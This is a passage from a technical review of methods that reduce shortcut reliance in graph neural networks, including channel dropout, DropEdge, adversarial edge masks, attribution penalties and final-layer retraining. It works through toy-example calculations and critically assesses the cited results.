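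There is also some evidence that reliance changed. When an ordinary GCN misclassified a graph with a tree base, it mostly chose "house", as expected if it used the tree as a cue. With CAL, the errors were less concentrated on that class. Sui and colleagues also show that CAL's attention falls mostly on the motifs, but attention weights are weaker evidence of reliance. The shortcut in these graphs is in the connections between nodes, so the experiment does not test dominance by edge features.

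### Withholding a channel at random

Channel dropout, or modality dropout, hides one channel in a random share of the training examples, so the network has to rely on the others. In the two-channel example, suppose that training sets the edge signal to zero half the time. At the weights reached after the first ordinary step, the node signal's average gradient would rise from 0.04 to 0.15, because hiding the edge signal restores the error it had removed.

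However, channel dropout would not change the final weights. The best node weight is 1.73 whether or not the edge signal is present, because the two signals err independently. The model still follows the edge signal whenever the two conflict, and the recovery fraction is zero. Channel dropout does have one practical benefit. Because the model has been trained on inputs with a channel set to zero, a user who learns that the edge channel has failed can switch it off.

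Replacing the edge signal with one from an unrelated example makes the signal less reliable during training, whereas removing it doesn't change how reliable it is when present. If training replaces the signal in more than 22% of cases, it agrees with the label less than 85% of the time, and the best predictor follows the node signal instead.

### Dropping edges

DropEdge works on the connections of a graph. In each layer and at each training step, it deletes every edge with probability $q$. Singh, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Random Edge-Dropping on Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks*, calculated how this changes a layer that averages a node's state with those of its neighbours. For a node with $d$ neighbours, the expected weight on the node's own state is

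$$\frac{1 - q^{d+1}}{(1-q)(d+1)}$$

When a node has four neighbours and no edges are dropped, the node and each neighbour have a weight of 0.20. If DropEdge removes half of the edges, the node's own weight rises to 0.39 and each neighbour's falls to 0.15. In a linear network with one layer, DropEdge therefore makes the output more sensitive to a node's own features and less sensitive to its neighbours'.

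No such general result holds for deeper networks, where information can reach a node along many paths. Singh and colleagues prove only that sensitivity falls for nodes exactly as many steps away as there are layers. They also calculated average sensitivities for six-layer networks on 100 molecular graphs, which rose for a node's own features and those of its immediate neighbours and fell for those of nodes further away.

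These results describe a network while edges are missing. The researchers switched DropEdge off for testing, as is usual. Their theory leaves out how dropping affects the learned weights, so it does not establish that the trained network relies more on node features. Results for the variant DropNode give reason for caution, because test accuracy tended to fall with more dropping on all five datasets and for both architectures, even though DropNode leaves the expected weights in each layer unchanged.

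The effect of DropEdge on accuracy depended on the task. On Cora and CiteSeer, two citation networks in which linked papers usually belong to the same class, GCN's test accuracy tended to rise with the dropping probability (rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.45). On Chameleon, Squirrel and TwitchDE, where neighbours often belong to different classes, test accuracy tended to fall (−0.72, −0.61 and −0.51) while training accuracy rose. The researchers conclude that the networks overfitted to short-range patterns, so a method that weakens one kind of reliance may encourage another. These are ordinary benchmark tests, so they provide no recovery fraction.

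The analysis also leaves out edge features, and DropEdge is poorly suited to rebalancing them. In the single-link version of the two-channel example, deleting the link removes both signals, so neither weight receives any gradient. This slows training but doesn't change the balance between the channels. Correcting reliance on edge features would require hiding the features while keeping the link.

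### Searching for the most harmful mask

Random deletion treats all connections alike. EdgeMask-DG\*, from Bhattacharya and Manwani (2026), in *EdgeMask-DG*, trains a second network to choose which ones to weaken. This mask network gives each edge a value $s$ between 0 and 1, based on the features of the two nodes it joins, and the value scales the message along that edge. The classifier minimises its classification loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the masked graph, while the mask network minimises

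$$-\mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\text{mean}(s)$$

The method first adds edges between nodes with similar features, then looks for a sparse mask that makes the classifier fail. Both steps assume that only the connections differ when conditions change, while node features and their relation to the labels stay the same.

Bhattacharya and Manwani tested the method on graphs from new sources, new periods or artificially altered data. The table compares it with ordinary training:

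| Test data | Measure | Ordinary training | EdgeMask-DG\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation networks | F1 | 65.2 | 73.8 |
| Cora | Accuracy | 68.2 | 83.2 |
| Amazon-Photo | Accuracy | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| Twitch | AUC | 52.2 | 59.3 |
| Facebook-100 | Accuracy | 52.8 | 52.1 |
| Elliptic (transactions) | F1 | 61.6 | 69.7 |
| ArXiv | Accuracy | 44.8 | 45.9 |

On Facebook-100, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training on average and clearly worse on the hardest test graph (45.4% against 50.5%). The researchers suggest that the connections may carry most of the signal there and that node features may be less informative. If so, choosing in advance which channel to trust pushed the network away from the more informative one.

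The largest gain, 15 points on Cora, is hard to credit to the masks. The shift in that dataset comes from synthetic spurious features, although the method assumes that features are stable. In a separate comparison, a model trained with EERM, an existing robust training method, scored 81.0% on Cora without masks or added edges, so the two steps together contributed only 2.2 points. Yet EERM scored only 70.5% in the main results. The effect of the added edges is also unclear. They raised EERM's accuracy on Cora by 1.6 points in one comparison and lowered it by 0.6 in another. With the added edges in place, the masks improved results by 0.3 to 1.1 points across all the test data.

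The final masks do not show what the classifier relies on either. On the citation networks, the mask network removed 68% of the added edges and 19% of the original ones. Bhattacharya and Manwani interpret this as pruning links that are specific to one source, but under their own optimality conditions, an ideal mask keeps an edge only if its message raises the classifier's loss by more than a threshold. The surviving edges are therefore the ones that raise the loss most. To test whether reliance changed, one could rewire the test graphs and count how many decisions flip before and after the correction.

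### Penalising attributions

If an annotator can mark the inputs that should not matter, training can penalise attributions to them. Ross and colleagues proposed this in 2017, with a penalty on the squared gradients of the model's log-probabilities with respect to the marked inputs.

For the two-channel example, the simplest equivalent is to add $\lambda w_e^2$ to the loss, where $w_e$ is the edge weight. As $\lambda$ increases, the edge weight shrinks from 0.98, but the model still follows the edge signal whenever the channels conflict until the weight falls below 0.43, at $\lambda \approx 0.35$. By then, the edge channel's attribution share has fallen from 63% to 50% with no gain in accuracy. Any stronger penalty fully restores accuracy. A researcher who tried only weaker penalties would conclude that reducing reliance does not help.

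#### Feedback on graph explanations

XIGL applies the idea to graphs. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, compute a gradient $s_j$ for each node and ask an expert which nodes are relevant ($e_j = 1$) and which are not ($e_j = 0$). Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j (1 - e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

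The denominator prevents a trivial solution in which the network becomes insensitive to all nodes. The experiments used known correct explanations instead of a human expert.

One dataset consisted of random graphs with coloured nodes, in which an attached motif determined the label. During training, each graph also contained a purple node for one label or a cyan node for the other, and these nodes were absent from the test data. The other dataset represented handwritten digits as graphs of image patches. The colour of some patches revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs, with feedback on all training graphs:

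| Architecture | Random graphs, no feedback | Random graphs, feedback | Digits, no feedback | Digits, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4% | 71.2% | 26.3% | 30.6% |
| GIN | 52.9% | 74.2% | 0.2% | 33.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8% | 70.5% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| GAT | 50.9% | 74.3% | 22.6% | 25.3% |

Since the motif determines the label, a network that didn't use the shortcut could in principle score 100% on the random graphs. Relative to that score, the recovery fractions are between 0.27 and 0.48. But accuracy with feedback had a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs, so the correction seems to have worked well in some runs and hardly at all in others.

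GIN's 0.2% accuracy on the digits is also puzzling, because a network that followed random colours would be right about 10% of the time. Either the test colours almost never matched the digit, or the figure is a fraction that should read 20%, in which case the gain would be about 13 points rather than 33.

Using gradients as the attribution may limit the method. A gradient measures the effect of changing an input by one unit, whatever the input's size. At the optimum of the two-channel example, the edge channel has only 24% of the squared gradients, although it determines the prediction whenever the channels conflict. Its share would have to fall below 10% before the node signal took over. In the random graphs, the misleading colours had a feature value of 100, compared with 1 for ordinary colours. A network could use the misleading colours with a gradient a hundredth as large, which would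 reduce the penalty by a factor of 10,000. Penalising gradient times input would avoid this.

Younesian and colleagues judge the correction by accuracy, and they acknowledge that correcting an explanation may not help if the explanation does not reflect how the network works. A control with randomly marked nodes would also be useful, since Shrestha and colleagues found that irrelevant image regions improved a question-answering model as much as relevant ones did. The control would test whether some of XIGL's gain comes from the penalty's general effect on training.

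Because expert feedback is expensive, XIGL can also use feedback on only selected graphs. With 100 of the 700 training graphs in the random-graph dataset annotated, no selection rule was reliably best. For GIN, choosing graphs at random gave the highest average on both datasets, and most of the differences between rules on the random-graph dataset were smaller than the variation between runs.

### Retraining the final layers

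Training with penalties or masks also updates the encoders. If the encoders have already learned both channels, changing how the final layers weight the two channels may be enough. This takes much less compute and helps locate the fault, because it can only succeed if the encoders have preserved the necessary information. A failure is inconclusive, as it was for retraining on selected edges.

The retraining data need a different balance from the original data, and the result depends on how researchers define the groups. In the two-channel example, giving equal weight to conflict and agreement examples would achieve nothing, because the edge signal is right in 77% of the conflicts. The groups have to separate cases where the edge signal is right from cases where it is wrong. Tripling the weight of the cases where it is wrong still leaves the edge signal more reliable than the node signal (86%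 against 85%), so the recovery fraction is zero. Quadrupling their weight reduces the edge signal's reliability to 83%, and recovery is complete.

*Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) applies final-layer retraining to six graph networks that classify nodes. It groups nodes by local homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that have the same label, and focuses on the group at the rare end of the scale. In a citation network such as PubMed, this group consists of papers whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes. The retraining uses GroupDRO, which repeatedly increases the weight of groups with high loss.

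The researchers compared retraining only the last linear layer, the whole two-layer classification head, and the entire network, all with the same method. For each partial option, they calculated the gain on the rare group as a share of the gain from full retraining. Among the 17 combinations of network and dataset with interpretable results, retraining the last layer alone achieved more than 70% of the full gain in eight, and retraining the head did so in 13. For GCN on PubMed, the shares were 21% for the last layer and 89% for the head.

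These shares measure gains relative to a fully retrained network, which may still have the original weakness, so they are not recovery fractions as defined above. On PubMed, GCN's macro-F1, a score that counts all classes equally, was 0.364 lower on the rare group than on the whole test set. Full retraining raised the rare group's score by 0.122, and retraining only the head raised it by 0.108. Retraining the head therefore achieved 89% of the gain from full retraining but closed only about 30% of the original gap.

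Gains on some nodes often came with losses on others, as in the two-channel example. Local homophily is also difficult to compute in practice because it requires the true labels of a node's neighbours, including some held back for testing.

It is also uncertain whether the networks had learned a shortcut. If they had adopted a rule that suits the majority of nodes, rare nodes should be harder to classify in every dataset. But on Amazon-ratings, where nodes with mostly same-class neighbours are rare, every network did better on those nodes than on the whole test set. Ness and colleagues therefore question whether rarity explains the failures. Their experiments measure accuracy on groups of nodes, so they do not show which input channel the retrained head uses.

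### When imbalanced data help

GroupDRO and similar methods assume that a network learns best when the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, report a case in which such data gave some of the worst results. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind large language models, on sequences of five integers. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. A run counted as a success if the network classified every example correctly in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong. Each figure below is the share of 30 runs that succeeded:

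| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The smaller network's results fit the usual advice, but the larger network did best on the most imbalanced data. The larger network gave a similar result when the task had three classes. It succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, in none when the shortcut was right a third of the time (chance level), and in 90% when it was right half of the time.

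The proposed explanation, shortcut saturation, is that once a network has learned the shortcut, most of the remaining gradient comes from examples where the shortcut fails, and a network with enough capacity can use that gradient to learn the true rule.

Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Chou and Hoang compared the average gradient from the exceptions with that from the other examples. In the one-layer networks, it was 1.0, 2.4 and 8.8 times as large for the three training sets. But once training has settled, the two groups' total gradients must cancel, so if 90% of the examples fit the shortcut, the average gradient from an exception must be nine times as large. Any network stuck on the shortcut would therefore have a ratio close to 8.8, and none of those runs succeeded.

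To examine reliance as well as accuracy, Chou and Hoang disabled individual attention heads and swapped their activations between examples, looking for heads that supported correct answers both when the shortcut was right and when it was wrong. One-layer networks with one head almost never formed such a head when the shortcut was right in 70% or 90% of training cases. With two heads and a shortcut that was right in 90% of cases, nine of 30 runs formed one, but only one run succeeded, so having such a head was not enough. They describe this evidence as correlational.

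With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs of the larger network reached perfect accuracy at 90%, but 15 of those 21 later lost it.

These results limit the case for balanced data but do not overturn it. When the shortcut is right half the time in a two-class task, it provides no information, so a network that fails has not learned the true rule. Balancing removed the benefit of using the shortcut but did not make the sum easier to learn. Imbalance can help only if the true rule explains the exceptions to the shortcut, as it does here. In the two-channel example, the node signal leaves 15% of the exceptions unexplained.

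### A missing experiment on edge features

No study described above combines an attribution-based diagnosis of dominance by edge features with rebalanced training and a test of the network under shift. Krajnc and colleagues come closest, but they used direct intervention instead of attribution to diagnose the copying of edge features, and they tried to stop it by restricting access to those features instead of rebalancing training. Scantlebury and colleagues' attributions and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' more regular graphs both concerned connections, not edge features.

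A planted cue would make the full experiment possible. Researchers could add an artificial bond feature to a set of molecules, make it match the label in 95% of training cases, and train a reference network on data where the feature is random. They could then compare the corrections by recovery fraction.

Testing at several levels of agreement would also reveal whether reliance had changed. Suppose that the edge signal in the two-channel example agrees with the label in a share $a$ of the test cases, and that the model follows the node signal in a random share $\lambda$ of the conflicts. Its accuracy is then

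$$(1 - \lambda)\,a + 0.85\,\lambda$$

The slope of accuracy against $a$ is the share of conflicts in which the model still follows the edge signal. A slope of zero means the edge signal no longer affects accuracy. A negative slope means the model has learned to predict the opposite of what the edge signal indicates, which an evaluator using only one shifted test set could mistake for recovery.
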